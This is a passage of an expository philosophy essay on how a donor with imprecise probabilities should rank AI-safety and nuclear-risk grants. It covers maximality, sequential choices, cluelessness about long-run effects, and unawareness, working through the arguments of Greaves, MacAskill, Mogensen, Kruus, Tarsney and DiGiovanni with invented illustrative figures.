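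Real studies are less reliable. Suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true. A donor who always follows it saves 8,000 expected lives on every function, before subtracting the cost of the study. But if it finds that transformative AI is coming soon, the member with q = 0.1 moves only to 0.31, and the one with q = 0.9 moves to 0.97. The committee still can't rank the AI and nuclear grants, so maximality permits the donor to fund nuclear work despite this finding. It also permits AI work after the opposite finding. A donor who acted against the finding in both cases would save 2,000 expected lives on every function, half as many as the pandemic grant would save without a study. The donor should decide how to act on each possible finding before paying for the study.

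### Rules for a funder

In all of these cases, the donor goes wrong by treating each round as a fresh decision. The donor can avoid this by choosing among policies, each of which specifies what to fund in each round and after each finding, and applying maximality to their total expected values. With two rounds and two options in each, the donor only has to compare the four rows of the first table.

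With more rounds the list soon becomes too long to write out, but the donor can instead pick any one member of the committee and follow that member's probabilities in every round. No other policy can dominate the resulting one, because none has a higher total on that member's function. With q = 0.5 the donor funds nuclear work in spring and AI work in autumn, and with q = 0.2 the donor funds nuclear work and then pandemic work. The guarantee no longer holds if the donor changes members between rounds. A donor who uses 0.7 in spring and 0.3 in autumn picks the pandemic grant both times, like the person who kept refusing to trade bus tickets. The donor can respond to new evidence by updating the chosen member's probabilities, without switching members.

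Elga could say that this donor effectively has an exact credence. The donor acts like someone with an exact credence, but does not claim that the evidence supports 0.5 over 0.2, and another donor with the same evidence may follow a different member. Lennertz describes this as accepting a probability for the purpose of acting, which differs from believing it. Elga leaves open whether several exact credences could be reasonable on the same evidence. If they could, the two sides would recommend much the same grants and disagree mainly about what the donor should believe.

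A donor who can't commit to a policy can still avoid the dominated row by funding nuclear work in spring. The total will then be undominated whatever the donor chooses in autumn. If the AI round came first, funding AI work would have the same effect.

Finally, the donor shouldn't keep switching causes when each switch reduces the good the grants do. Suppose the donor alternates between AI and nuclear grants for ten rounds, and each switch loses 300 expected lives because the donor has to recruit new advisers and learn the field again. The five AI grants and five nuclear grants together save 50,000 expected lives on every function, minus 2,700 for the nine switches. Making all the AI grants first would require only one switch and save 2,400 more lives on every function, provided that the grants do as much good in either order. If delay makes AI grants less valuable on some functions, the donor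 has to include that in the totals. Switching in response to new evidence can do enough good to make up for the lives lost, but the donor should first compare the switch with the rest of the policy.

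## Adding long-run effects to the comparison

So far the donor has counted only effects that people could roughly foresee. But besides lowering the chance of a catastrophe, a grant pays salaries, moves people to new cities and changes who meets whom, and the results continue for as long as people exist. If those results matter far more than the ones the donor has calculated, the ranking may be based on the wrong effects.

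### Effects that never die away

*The Cluelessness Objection*, a page on a website about utilitarianism, introduces the problem by imagining a doctor who, many centuries ago, saved the life of a pregnant woman who turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Mogensen repeats a more direct story. According to the priest Max Tremmel, his predecessor at Passau cathedral once saved a boy from drowning in the Danube, and the boy was Hitler.

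Lenman drew a general conclusion from such possibilities. If we judge an action by its consequences, we have to count all of them. Most lie in a future that nobody can foresee, and together these probably outweigh the ones we can foresee. So we have hardly any idea which of two actions has better consequences, and we cannot use a moral theory based on consequences to choose between them.

Greaves rejects the reply that distant effects shrink like ripples on a pond. Her example is helping an old woman across the road. You and she both get home slightly later, which delays other people by a few seconds. If one of them conceives a child that day, a few seconds will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child they have. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a result of your helping. The number of people affected grows with each generation.

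Another reply is that the good and bad effects cancel out, but random effects don't cancel exactly. If each of n independent effects is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, the total is typically about √(2n/π) away from zero, which is 8 for a hundred effects and 800 for a million. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will actually turn out better than another.

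Unforeseeable long-run effects are less of a problem than they seem, because people choose by expected value. For every story in which helping the old woman leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If you give the two stories in each pair equal credence, their contributions to the difference in expected value cancel exactly, leaving only the foreseeable effects. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

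Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers, as in the cube factory example. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unrestricted version. Medical researchers also start from "flat" prior probabilities when analysing trials, so someone who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following their doctor's advice. Two stories that differ only in which action comes first seem a clear case for equal probabilities. The donor can therefore ignore the chance that hiring one more AI researcher will change who is born in 2150.

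### Real reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks other cases are harder. You face complex cluelessness about two actions if

- you have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first would tend to be substantially better,
- you have some reasons to think that those of the second would, and
- it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Greaves's main example is giving away nets that protect children from malaria. Saving a child adds a person to the population, but parents may have fewer children when child deaths fall. Some studies find that births fall by about the number of deaths averted, and others that they fall by less. A larger population could strain the environment or produce more inventors. Outside money for health care may also reduce the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments differ in kind, so they can't be matched in opposing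 pairs as the stories about the dictator were, and the donor has no basis for assuming that they balance.

The two grants also fit this description. Safety research could make an AI disaster less likely, or it could reassure companies so much that they deploy risky systems sooner. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make a nuclear war less destructive, or it could make leaders less afraid of starting one.

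Greaves also asks why such choices feel so uncomfortable. If every option is permissible, as under maximality, the donor seems to be in the position of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two identical bales of hay, and could just pick one. Greaves tentatively suggests that in complex cases it may be indeterminate whether an option is permissible, because the probability functions in the set require different actions. The donor must then act even though there is no definite fact about whether the action is allowed.

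### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen applies complex cluelessness to a choice between two charities. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on an average wish. The nets seem obviously better, but Mogensen challenges this as follows.

1. An impartial donor should compare the total consequences of the two gifts.
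2. On every reasonable probability function, almost all of the difference in expected value comes from possible long-term effects.
3. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that the donor should have a set of probability functions.
4. The set is wide enough to include a function on which Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
5. Maximality is the correct decision rule.

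It follows that the donor need not prefer the nets. (Nor need the donor prefer Make-A-Wish.)

The claim about long-term effects depends on how much the future might contain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that if there is even a 1% chance of a vast civilisation in space, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a billion billion lives. Nets could change the risk by at least that much, in either direction, through their effects on economic growth, the environment or the pace of invention. Someone could reject this step by giving later lives less weight simply because they come later, though few philosophers would.

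The claim about the width of the set is the hardest to defend. Mogensen admits that it cannot be proved and that the argument rests largely on intuition. Nobody has a good theory of how wide a set should be for a given body of evidence, and people don't always know exactly what their evidence is, which makes a proof harder. Mogensen thinks the intuition is strong and common enough that opponents should have to argue against it. Mogensen claims only that nobody can rule out maximality.

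Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, thinks Mogensen understates the uncertainty, for example by leaving out what alien civilisations might do with the parts of space that humans don't settle. Buhler also objects that Mogensen is still inclined to accept the usual priorities of effective altruists without explaining why. Mogensen compares this to believing ordinary things without having an answer to every sceptical argument.

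Only a short passage of the paper concerns AI. Someone who accepts that long-term effects dominate might give up on both charities and try to prevent extinction directly, for example by raising awareness of the dangers of AI or synthetic biology. Mogensen replies that there is no good evidence that such efforts work and none is on the way, so people have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where we can check them. He therefore expects that maximality wouldn't require anyone to choose these efforts, but says the question needs more study.

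### The size and the sign of the future

The donor can consider that question using P1, P2 and P3, the three probability functions under which the AI grant ranked first when each grant removed a thousandth of the risk it targets. As before, uncertainty about the size of the future cancels out if both catastrophes would destroy the same future, but uncertainty about whether that future would be good does not.

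Suppose the future would contain M lives, and that a committee member has credence g that they would be good on balance and 1 − g that they would be equally bad. Counting the 8 billion people alive now as a loss in either case, a catastrophe would destroy

V = 8 billion + (2g − 1) × M

Suppose M is 100 trillion lives, the smallest of three estimates used in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). If g is 51%, V is about 2 trillion lives, and on P1's risks the AI grant is worth about 10 million lives and the nuclear grant about 4 million. If g is 49%, V is about minus 2 trillion, and the grants are worth about minus 10 million and minus 4 million. Keeping the money then ranks first, and the nuclear grant ranks above the AI grant because it does less to prolong a bad future.

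A committee with members on both sides of 50% can't rank the grants. It can't even rank either grant above doing nothing, although both were better on all four functions when the donor counted only foreseeable effects.

Kruus (2025) assesses this doubt in *Axiological Cluelessness*. People live longer than they used to and arguably extend moral concern more widely, which gives some grounds for optimism. Kruus weighs this against the suffering of farmed and wild animals, and the possibility that most future beings will be digital minds whose welfare nobody can predict. Kruus also argues that forecasts become unreliable long before the thousands or millions of years that matter here. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, thinks people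 can read too much into this result, because the experts stayed significantly above chance. But Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

Kruus considers the extreme case in which people know nothing about whether the far future would be good. Kruus then gives good and bad futures equal probability, so the future's expected value is zero and preventing extinction is worth only the lives of people now living. Kruus applies this to a published estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction from pandemics by a hundredth. The loss from extinction falls from 10 million billion life-years to 400 billion, which makes the spending 25,000 times less cost-effective. The spending was more cost-effective than GiveWell's best charities on five of six estimates of the risk before this adjustment, and on only one after it.

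Most of this no longer holds if the probabilities are even slightly unequal. If the chance that the saved life-years would be good on balance is 50.1%, the spending beats the charities on four of the six estimates. Kruus spreads the probability evenly over futures from wholly good to wholly bad, so the average good future has a net value of half the maximum, or 5 million billion life-years. The expected value of the future is then (0.501 − 0.499) times that, or 10,000 billion life-years, which is 25 times the value of everyone now alive.

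If g is exactly 50%, V is 8 billion, and the donor's original ranking of the AI and nuclear grants stands. But exactly 50% is hard to justify. Kruus defends it with Greaves's reasoning about simple cluelessness, arguing that every possible utopia has an equally plausible dystopia as its counterpart. The reasons for optimism and pessimism that Kruus lists are not symmetric, though. Rising life expectancy and the suffering of farmed animals are different kinds of evidence, so this looks much more like complex cluelessness. A donor who uses sets would probably include values of g on both sides of 50%, and with a future this large, even a range of 49% to 51% leaves the two grants unranked.

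### When the two losses differ

The two catastrophes may destroy different things. A nuclear war that killed everyone would leave no civilisation on Earth, but an AI system that took power from humans might go on to settle other star systems. Greaves and MacAskill point out that such a future could contain an enormous number of AI beings whose lives might matter morally.

Let F be the value of the future if neither catastrophe happens, and let A be its value after an AI catastrophe. If a nuclear catastrophe leaves nothing, the loss is F, while the loss from an AI catastrophe is F − A. The table uses P1's risks and sets F at plus or minus 8 billion lives to keep the figures comparable with the earlier ones.

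| Future with no catastrophe | Future after an AI catastrophe | AI grant | Nuclear grant | Best on P1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Empty | 40,000 | 16,000 | AI |
| Good | 90% as good | 4,000 | 16,000 | Nuclear |
| Good | Twice as good | −40,000 | 16,000 | Nuclear |
| Good | As bad as the other is good | 80,000 | 16,000 | AI |
| Bad | Empty | −40,000 | −16,000 | Neither |
| Bad | Twice as bad | 40,000 | −16,000 | AI |

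*Expected value in lives, in invented figures.*

The last row is a version of a point Greaves and MacAskill make in defence of AI work. Preventing an AI takeover could do good even if it would be bad for civilisation to continue, because a civilisation will exist either way and the work could improve it. This defence doesn't apply to preventing a nuclear war that would have killed everyone. Kruus accepts most of this, but suspects that improving a future civilisation is harder than helping people now.

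The third row is the most uncomfortable for a donor who favours AI work. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks it is unclear whether space settlement by humans would be better than settlement by AI systems with different goals, because the two could differ in many ways. Many people would find it absurd that an AI takeover might be an improvement, but little of that reaction is based on evidence about what an AI civilisation would be like, since there is almost none.

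For the ranking, only the ratio of the two losses matters. Call it λ:

λ = AI loss / nuclear loss

If the future is good and nuclear war leaves nothing, λ is 1 − A/F. So λ is 0.1 if the AI civilisation would be 90% as good as the human one, and 2 if it would be as bad as the human one is good (A = −F). λ could also be 2 without a bad AI civilisation. If an AI catastrophe left nothing, and survivors of a nuclear war rebuilt a civilisation that was permanently half as good, the AI catastrophe would destroy all of F and the nuclear war half of it.

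| λ | P1: AI grant, nuclear grant | P2: AI grant, nuclear grant | P3: AI grant, nuclear grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4, 16 | 16, 80 | 160, 80 |
| 1 | 40, 16 | 160, 80 | 1,600, 80 |
| 2 | 80, 16 | 320, 80 | 3,200, 80 |

*Thousands of expected lives, with the nuclear loss fixed at 8 billion lives.*

The AI grant is ahead on P1 if λ is above 0.4, on P2 if it is above 0.5, and on P3 if it is above 0.05. It is therefore ahead on all three functions when λ is 1 or 2, but the nuclear grant is ahead on P1 and P2 when λ is 0.1. If λ can be anywhere from 0.1 to 2 for every member, the grants are incomparable even without P4, the AI-sceptical function that blocked the original ranking.

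If only P3 thought that λ might be 0.1, the ranking would hold, because P3 puts the AI risk at 20% and would still value the AI grant twice as highly as the nuclear one. The donor therefore needs each member's view about λ, not one range for everyone.

Unequal losses can also restore a ranking. If λ were above 2 on all four functions, including P4, the AI grant would be ahead on all of them. Someone might hold this view because people in the Southern Hemisphere would probably survive a nuclear war and could eventually rebuild. But the donor's figures may already include part of this, because the nuclear chain had a separate step for whether humanity dies out or never recovers. The donor shouldn't count the chance of recovery again in λ.

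### How long the benefit lasts

A grant that prevents a catastrophe in 2040 doesn't guarantee that civilisation will survive the next million years, because something else may end it in 2200. Tarsney built two models to test whether influence on the far future fades so quickly that helping people now does more good.

One option in the models is to spend $1 million on vitamin A supplements for children, which would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to spend it on reducing existential risk. Tarsney estimates the effect of the second option from the share of human labour that the money buys. Five billion people working 2,000 hours a year for 1,000 years would supply 10 million billion hours. The $1 million pays for 20,000 of those hours, or two trillionths of the total. Tarsney takes a hundredth of this share, 2 in 100 trillion, as the change in the probability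 that humanity survives.

The value of survival then depends mainly on r, the yearly chance that a later event wipes out the difference the money made. If r is constant, the chance that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt). In the model where humanity eventually spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk does more good than vitamin A if r is below about 0.000135. At that rate the difference lasts 7,400 years on average and has a 26% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The most pessimistic published estimate Tarsney knows of is a 50% chance that humanity won't survive the century. That implies a yearly rate of 0.0069, about 50 times the 0.000135 threshold, but nobody knows whether the rate will stay that high.

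When r is uncertain, the lowest rates account for most of the difference's expected duration. Suppose there is a 99% chance that r is 0.7% and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The difference lasts 143 years on average in the first case and a million years in the second, so its expected duration is about 10,100 years, and nearly all of that comes from the 1% case. Tarsney concludes that the case for working on the far future looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views about the world it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

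Fading doesn't affect the ranking of the AI and nuclear grants if their benefits fade at the same rate, but the rates may differ. A nuclear crisis that diplomats defuse in 2040 can recur in 2050, while Greaves and MacAskill expect that an AI system in control of civilisation could stay in control for as long as civilisation lasts. Preventing a takeover might therefore protect the future for longer than preventing one war. But a method that keeps one generation of AI systems under control may fail with the next. If the AI grant's benefit lasts half as long as the nuclear grant's, and each extra year is equally valuable, the effect on the ranking is the same as halving λ, which alone would make the two grants tie on P2.

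### Could AI work be worthless, or harmful?

Greaves and MacAskill reply to the worry about sets of probabilities. They estimate that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On these figures, $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and $100 lowers it by 1 in a trillion. If the future contains 100 trillion people, $100 saves 100 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 if it is spent on malaria nets.

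AI work would be worse than nets only if the figures were much lower. If the risk were 0.001% and $1 billion removed 0.001% of it, then with the same future population $100 would save only 0.001 lives. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable as a best guess. They also doubt, though with less confidence, that any reasonable representor contains a function on which AI work does so little.

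We can't use their reply to rank the AI grant against the nuclear grant, because nuclear work could also save far more lives than nets. The reply would still help the donor if it showed that the AI grant is at least better than spending nothing. But they defend a lower limit on how much good AI work does, and it may also do harm.

DiGiovanni answers that they greatly underrate this possibility. He considers research on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing damage even if they have bad goals, but which might also speed up AI development, make companies complacent, or draw people away from more useful safety work. In his illustration, this research could lower the chance that AI systems take over and settle space by as much as 2 percentage points or raise it by as much as 1. He says he made these numbers up, since his point is that nothing justifies a narrower range. He also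 thinks there may be important effects that nobody has thought of.

If the donor uses those proportions, the AI grant could remove up to one thousandth of the AI risk or add up to half a thousandth. On P1, it is worth between −20,000 and 40,000 lives. It is incomparable with both the nuclear grant and keeping the money. The nuclear grant could also backfire, so the same doubt can apply to it.

DiGiovanni also mentions that AI safety work could raise the risk of extinction from other causes, such as a war between great powers. The donor would then have to subtract that increase from the grant's benefit. On P1, the AI grant lowers the total risk by 5 in a million and the nuclear grant by 2 in a million. If the AI grant also raised the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 3 in a million, perhaps because safer AI was more useful to armies, the two grants would lower the total risk equally. Since P1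 puts the nuclear risk at 0.2%, this would take a relative increase of only 0.15%.

Greaves and MacAskill think it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. This seems right as a best guess, because people who aim at a result usually do better than chance at producing it. But for a donor who uses maximality, success has to outweigh harm on every probability function in the set, and DiGiovanni has to defend only one function where it doesn't. He has named plausible ways for the work to backfire, but nobody has measured how large those effects are, so the dispute is about whether the donor may exclude a function without a measurement.

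### Estimating anyway

A defender of exact credences can accept that these questions are hard and still deny that they require a special method. On this view, the value of an AI civilisation is harder to estimate than the effect of a crisis hotline, but the donor can handle both in the same way, by settling on a credence for each uncertain matter and going by expected value. Greaves describes this reply without ruling it out. Mogensen calls a similar reply naive because it hides how thin the evidence is, but people can choose by an exact credence and still admit that they aren't sure, as Carr argued about coins.

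The donor's best guess may be less arbitrary than it sounds. If the donor adopts P2's risks, the AI grant is ahead when the average value of λ is above 0.5. Equal credence in 0.1, 1 and 2 gives an average of about 1.03, and spreading credence evenly over orders of magnitude from 0.1 to 2 gives about 0.63. The AI grant is ahead either way, though by very different margins. But suppose the donor adds a fourth equally likely possibility, that the AI civilisation would be twice as good as the human one. In that case λ is −1, and the average falls from 1.03 to 0.525. This is barely above 0.5, so the ranking depends on how much credence the donor gives this strange possibility.

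Everyday decisions offer some support for estimating. Greaves notes that the three conditions for complex cluelessness also hold when a government decides whether to go to war, or when someone chooses a degree, a job or whether to have children. In these cases there are good arguments on each side and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most people make a sensible judgment and aren't especially troubled. Greaves takes this to mean either that people worry too much about charity or that the three conditions don't fully explain the worry.

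Someone choosing a job, though, mostly cares about the next few decades of a few people's lives and can see how similar choices turned out for others. We have no comparable evidence about how civilisations fare under AI rule.

A donor with an exact credence can also have reason to keep investigating. A good argument would change the donor's estimate of λ a lot, while the estimate of how many births an extra salary will affect in 2150 hardly matters and won't improve with study. If λ can reverse the ranking, a donor who has spent months on the details of the hotline and an afternoon on λ has divided the time badly. It is uncertain how much further study would help. Philosophers might make progress on whether AI systems have lives that can go well or badly, but nobody will observe the far future in time to correct the estimate.

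## Allowing for consequences nobody has thought of

A donor who can't estimate λ at least knows what to study. But some consequences of a grant have never occurred to anyone, and people picture many others only vaguely. Philosophers call this unawareness. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness leaves an impartial donor with no reason to prefer either grant to the other, or to keeping the money.

### How unawareness differs from uncertainty

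To calculate an expected value, you need a list of every possible outcome. Someone betting on a die can list all six, but the donor can't list all the ways the future could go, for two reasons.

The possibilities the donor has thought of are coarse, and "misaligned AI takes over" alone covers an enormous number of different futures. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, the AI turns everything it can reach in space into paperclips. In another, it leaves humans 1% of that space. Suppose the first future is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. One reasonable person might give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 within the hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis worth 0.2. Another might reverse the weights, which makes it worth 0.8. Nobody has evidence that settles the weights, and each of these futures is a rough description of many more specific ones.

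Other possibilities haven't occurred to the donor. DiGiovanni collects them in a "catch-all", a hypothesis covering every possible world that the donor's other hypotheses leave out. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the distant future. They probably wouldn't have thought of bringing the scientific revolution forward, and might have backed spreading Christianity by force. A reader asking about the argument in *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026) suggested gunpowder as another example. The alchemists who developed it were looking for eternal life, and could hardly have given a sensible probability to modern warfare.

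Greaves and MacAskill don't think unawareness is a deeper problem than ordinary uncertainty, because in both cases people lack information about the consequences but can still weigh the possibilities against each other. DiGiovanni replies that unaware people, unlike uncertain ones, don't know which outcomes they are weighing. This matters more for impartial altruists than for most people, because they care about what happens to every being in every future, and a phrase like "misaligned AI takes over" leaves out nearly all of that.

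### Three premises and a conclusion

DiGiovanni first made the argument in a series of essays in 2025. His June 2026 summary, *Cluelessness*, divides it into three premises.

1. The normative premise: to be justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, you must expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences of both, would give the first a higher expected value.
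2. The conceptual premise: if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting that this idealised self would rank the first action higher, lower or equal. The two actions are then incomparable.
3. The empirical premise: people's understanding of the consequences of any two actions really is that coarse.

The conclusion is that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on impartial grounds.

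DiGiovanni uses "expect" loosely, so you don't need to know what your idealised self would say, or to calculate anything. But to rely on a rule of thumb, such as "work on the bigger danger", you need a reason to think that it tracks total consequences. In the conceptual premise, DiGiovanni rejects exact expected values and also the weaker idea that people should always form a best guess about which action is better.

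The conclusion covers only impartial reasons. DiGiovanni thinks people still have reason to be honest and compassionate, whatever the total consequences. He also limits the conclusion to the present. When a reader asked whether humans would always be clueless, he answered that they are probably clueless now about how any two actions compare, but that far more evidence and better theories could change this.

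His test for comparing actions is dominance, which the donor already uses. But the set must now include every reasonable way of filling in the coarse hypotheses and the catch-all, so the donor needs to know how much this widens the set.

### A model of an AI safety programme

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with the example he used against Greaves and MacAskill, research on AI control. He sorts the long-run future into four outcomes and gives a range for the value of each. He also gives ranges for how much the research changes the probability of three of them. These determine the change for the fourth, the malevolent outcome, because the four changes must add up to zero.

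| Outcome | Change in probability, in percentage points | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue: AI systems that disempower humans fix their own values in place and settle space | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent: relatively benevolent humans do so | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent: relatively malevolent humans do so | Whatever balances the others | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Other: everything else, including the catch-all | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

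He calls all of these ranges guesses.

In one favourable case, the research lowers the probability of the rogue outcome by 2 points. It raises the benevolent outcome by 1 point, the malevolent one by 0.1 and "other" by 0.9. If these outcomes are worth 0.7, 2, −0.2 and 0, the research changes the expected value of the future by

−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = +0.0058

For an unfavourable case, keep everything the same except that the benevolent outcome is worth only 0.2. Perhaps even well-meaning humans would be too stubborn about philosophical questions to use the future well. The result is

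−0.02 × 0.7 + 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.001 × (−0.2) + 0.009 × 0 = −0.0122

The break-even value for the benevolent outcome is 1.42, about twice the value of the rogue outcome, because only half of the probability taken from the rogue outcome goes to the benevolent one and most of the rest goes to outcomes worth 0. Someone who valued the benevolent outcome at 1.2 and the rogue one at 0.7 would clearly prefer the humans but still get a negative result.

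DiGiovanni assumes for simplicity that any value in one range can go with any value in another. This favors his conclusion. Someone who values the rogue outcome at 0.7, because AI minds might flourish, would need an unusual view of humans to value the benevolent outcome at only 0.2. The donor could exclude that combination, as they excluded combinations of AI and nuclear risk that nobody could sensibly hold.

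Excluding it would still not settle the sign. In another of his examples, the research lowers the probability of the rogue outcome by 0.2 points. The rogue outcome has a value of 0.1, the benevolent one 0.6 and "other" −0.2. If the whole 0.2 points goes to the benevolent outcome, expected value rises by 0.0010. If four-fifths of it goes to "other", for example because the research intensifies a race that ends in a great-power war, expected value falls by 0.0003. The research does good only if more than three-eighths of the probability goes to the benevolent outcome. A donor who agrees that the research makes a rogue outcome less likely, and that benevolent humans would be much better, would still have to know where the probability goes to tell whether the research helps.

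A defender of exact probabilities could take the midpoint of every range. The probability of the rogue outcome then falls by 0.5 percentage points, the probabilities of the benevolent and "other" outcomes each rise by 0.25, and the total is +0.0019. The total stays positive unless the rogue outcome is worth more than about 0.88. DiGiovanni would object that the midpoints of made-up ranges are also made up. That is true, but it also weakens the model as evidence. The model shows how the sign could depend on guesses, but a reader who thinks DiGiovanni's ranges include unreasonable views can accept the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion.

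### The same exercise for a nuclear programme

DiGiovanni gives no nuclear example, so the figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose a programme of crisis hotlines and fail-safe reviews lowers the probability of a large nuclear war by d. Let U be the value of the future without such a war and W its value after one, on the same scale as before. The programme then changes the expected value of the future by

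d × (U − W)

plus any side effects.

| Case | d, in percentage points | U | W | Side effect | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The programme works as intended | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.0024 |
| Leaders feel safer and take more risks | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.0008 |
| Survivors of a war build a better world | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.0006 |
| Governments neglect AI | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.0026 | −0.0002 |

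The third case has some support from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who has argued that an early nuclear war with weaker weapons could serve as a warning that keeps humanity from a worse war later. In the fourth case, diplomats who work on warheads have less time for AI, which moves 0.2 points of probability from a benevolent outcome worth 2 to a rogue outcome worth 0.7.

People understand the mechanisms here much better. Analysts can trace how a false alarm might lead to a launch and how a phone call might stop it, and Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963. A donor could reasonably decide that no sensible view makes hotlines raise the risk of war, and drop the second case. (The same confidence is harder to justify for a campaign against high alert.)

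But even knowing d exactly doesn't help with the third and fourth cases. If d is positive, the sign of d × (U − W) depends on whether the future without a war would be better than the future after one, and the donor's uncertainty about AI is all part of U. The nuclear programme preserves a future in which AI may take over, so the sign of its value is clearer in only one respect, and the remaining doubts are much the same as for the AI programme.

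Even if the nuclear programme were clearly better than doing nothing, that wouldn't be enough to rank it first. Suppose the donor ruled out all three unfavourable cases, so that the nuclear programme was worth between +0.001 and +0.003 on every function, and the AI programme between −0.0122 and +0.0058. Only the nuclear programme would then be better than doing nothing on every function. But the AI programme would still be ahead on the functions that gave it +0.0058, so the two would be incomparable. DiGiovanni makes this point in general terms, and it is a useful warning against assuming that a "robustly good" option is better than the alternatives.

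### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

MacAskill treats unpredictable good and bad effects as cancelling out, as Greaves does in the simple cases. If this also held for the consequences nobody has thought of, the donor could consider only the effects that people can estimate.

DiGiovanni replies that not knowing which direction the unforeseen consequences favour doesn't make the two sides equal. In his example, someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then realises that the campaign might help misaligned AI systems take over by winning them human sympathy. They now have some reason to expect that more bad effects remain undiscovered. To work out how much more pessimistic to be, they would need to know how likely they were to notice each kind of effect. People who like to act may mostly think of reasons for acting, while anxious people may mostly think of dangers. Nobody knows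 how these biases balance, so assuming that they cancel exactly is arbitrary.

A commenter, Robi Rahman, drew the opposite lesson, arguing that if a discovery shows something about the direction of your errors, you should correct for it and act on the new estimate. DiGiovanni answered that the discovery suggests corrections in several directions, and that not knowing which way to correct is different from having no correction to make.

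Robert Jones raised a harder question in the session with Tremlett and DiGiovanni. Joyce, who defends using sets of probabilities, describes an urn of coins that are black on one side and grey on the other. For every coin with a chance x of landing grey, there is another with a chance 1 − x. Joyce accepts that your credence in grey should be exactly 0.5, however widely the chances are spread. Jones asked why people shouldn't treat the catch-all the same way, since any reason to think it lopsided is one somebody has already thought of and can weigh like any other. DiGiovanni answered that people can have general reasons to think the unknown possibilities aren't symmetric, even if they can't name any of them. He would build the set by proceeding as someone with exact credences would, but including all the candidates wherever picking one would seem arbitrary.

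DiGiovanni seems right that the urn is a poor model, because its symmetry comes from known contents and nobody has counted the contents of the catch-all. But Jones also asked whether the biases widen the set by a limited amount, and DiGiovanni's case is weaker there. Across P1 to P3, the AI grant's smallest lead over the nuclear grant was 24,000 lives, on P1. Suppose the catch-all could shift the difference between the grants by up to c lives in either direction on every function. The ranking then holds until c exceeds 24,000. The possibility of bias shows that c is greater than zero, but the empirical premise requires c to exceed the known lead for every pair of actions. DiGiovanni defends this by arguing that almost nothing constrains c, which is a judgment rather than an estimate.

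West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, models people as unaware because they haven't had time to work out everything that follows from the facts they know. West argues that the remaining unawareness can then be bounded and estimated. The model suits consequences that someone could deduce with more thought, but it seems less suited to those that depend on facts nobody knows yet, such as how other civilisations in space behave.

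### Does intuition beat chance?

Gregory Lewis applies the argument from forecasters' success to choosing between actions. Forecasters can't list every consequence either, yet they beat chance, so a similar process should give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions are better.

DiGiovanni notes that there is no record for the distant future, and that forecasters usually deal with a different kind of subject. They predict wars and elections, where surprises are usually variations on familiar patterns, while the donor's question involves superintelligent AI, where we may be unaware of whole mechanisms. Appealing to a further intuition, that our intuitions are probably reliable enough, raises the same problem about that intuition.

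Being right more often than not isn't enough either. Suppose your guesses are right 55% of the time, each correct guess gains 1, and each wrong guess loses 3 because the effects you overlook are large. You lose 0.8 per guess on average. Under maximality, Lewis has to show that intuition produces more total value than chance on every reasonable probability function. A donor with precise credences could accept DiGiovanni's doubts, shrink the estimated benefit, and still act on it.

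Lewis and the researcher Carl Shulman also say that people make better decisions in practice when they use exact numbers. DiGiovanni thinks this argument is circular, because to say that a method does better on average over many past decisions, you have to give each kind of decision a weight, and those weights are themselves an exact distribution.

### Everyday choices and past surprises

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that people also make ordinary decisions with incomplete models. Eating a sandwich when hungry is clearly reasonable, even though nobody can list every consequence of doing so.

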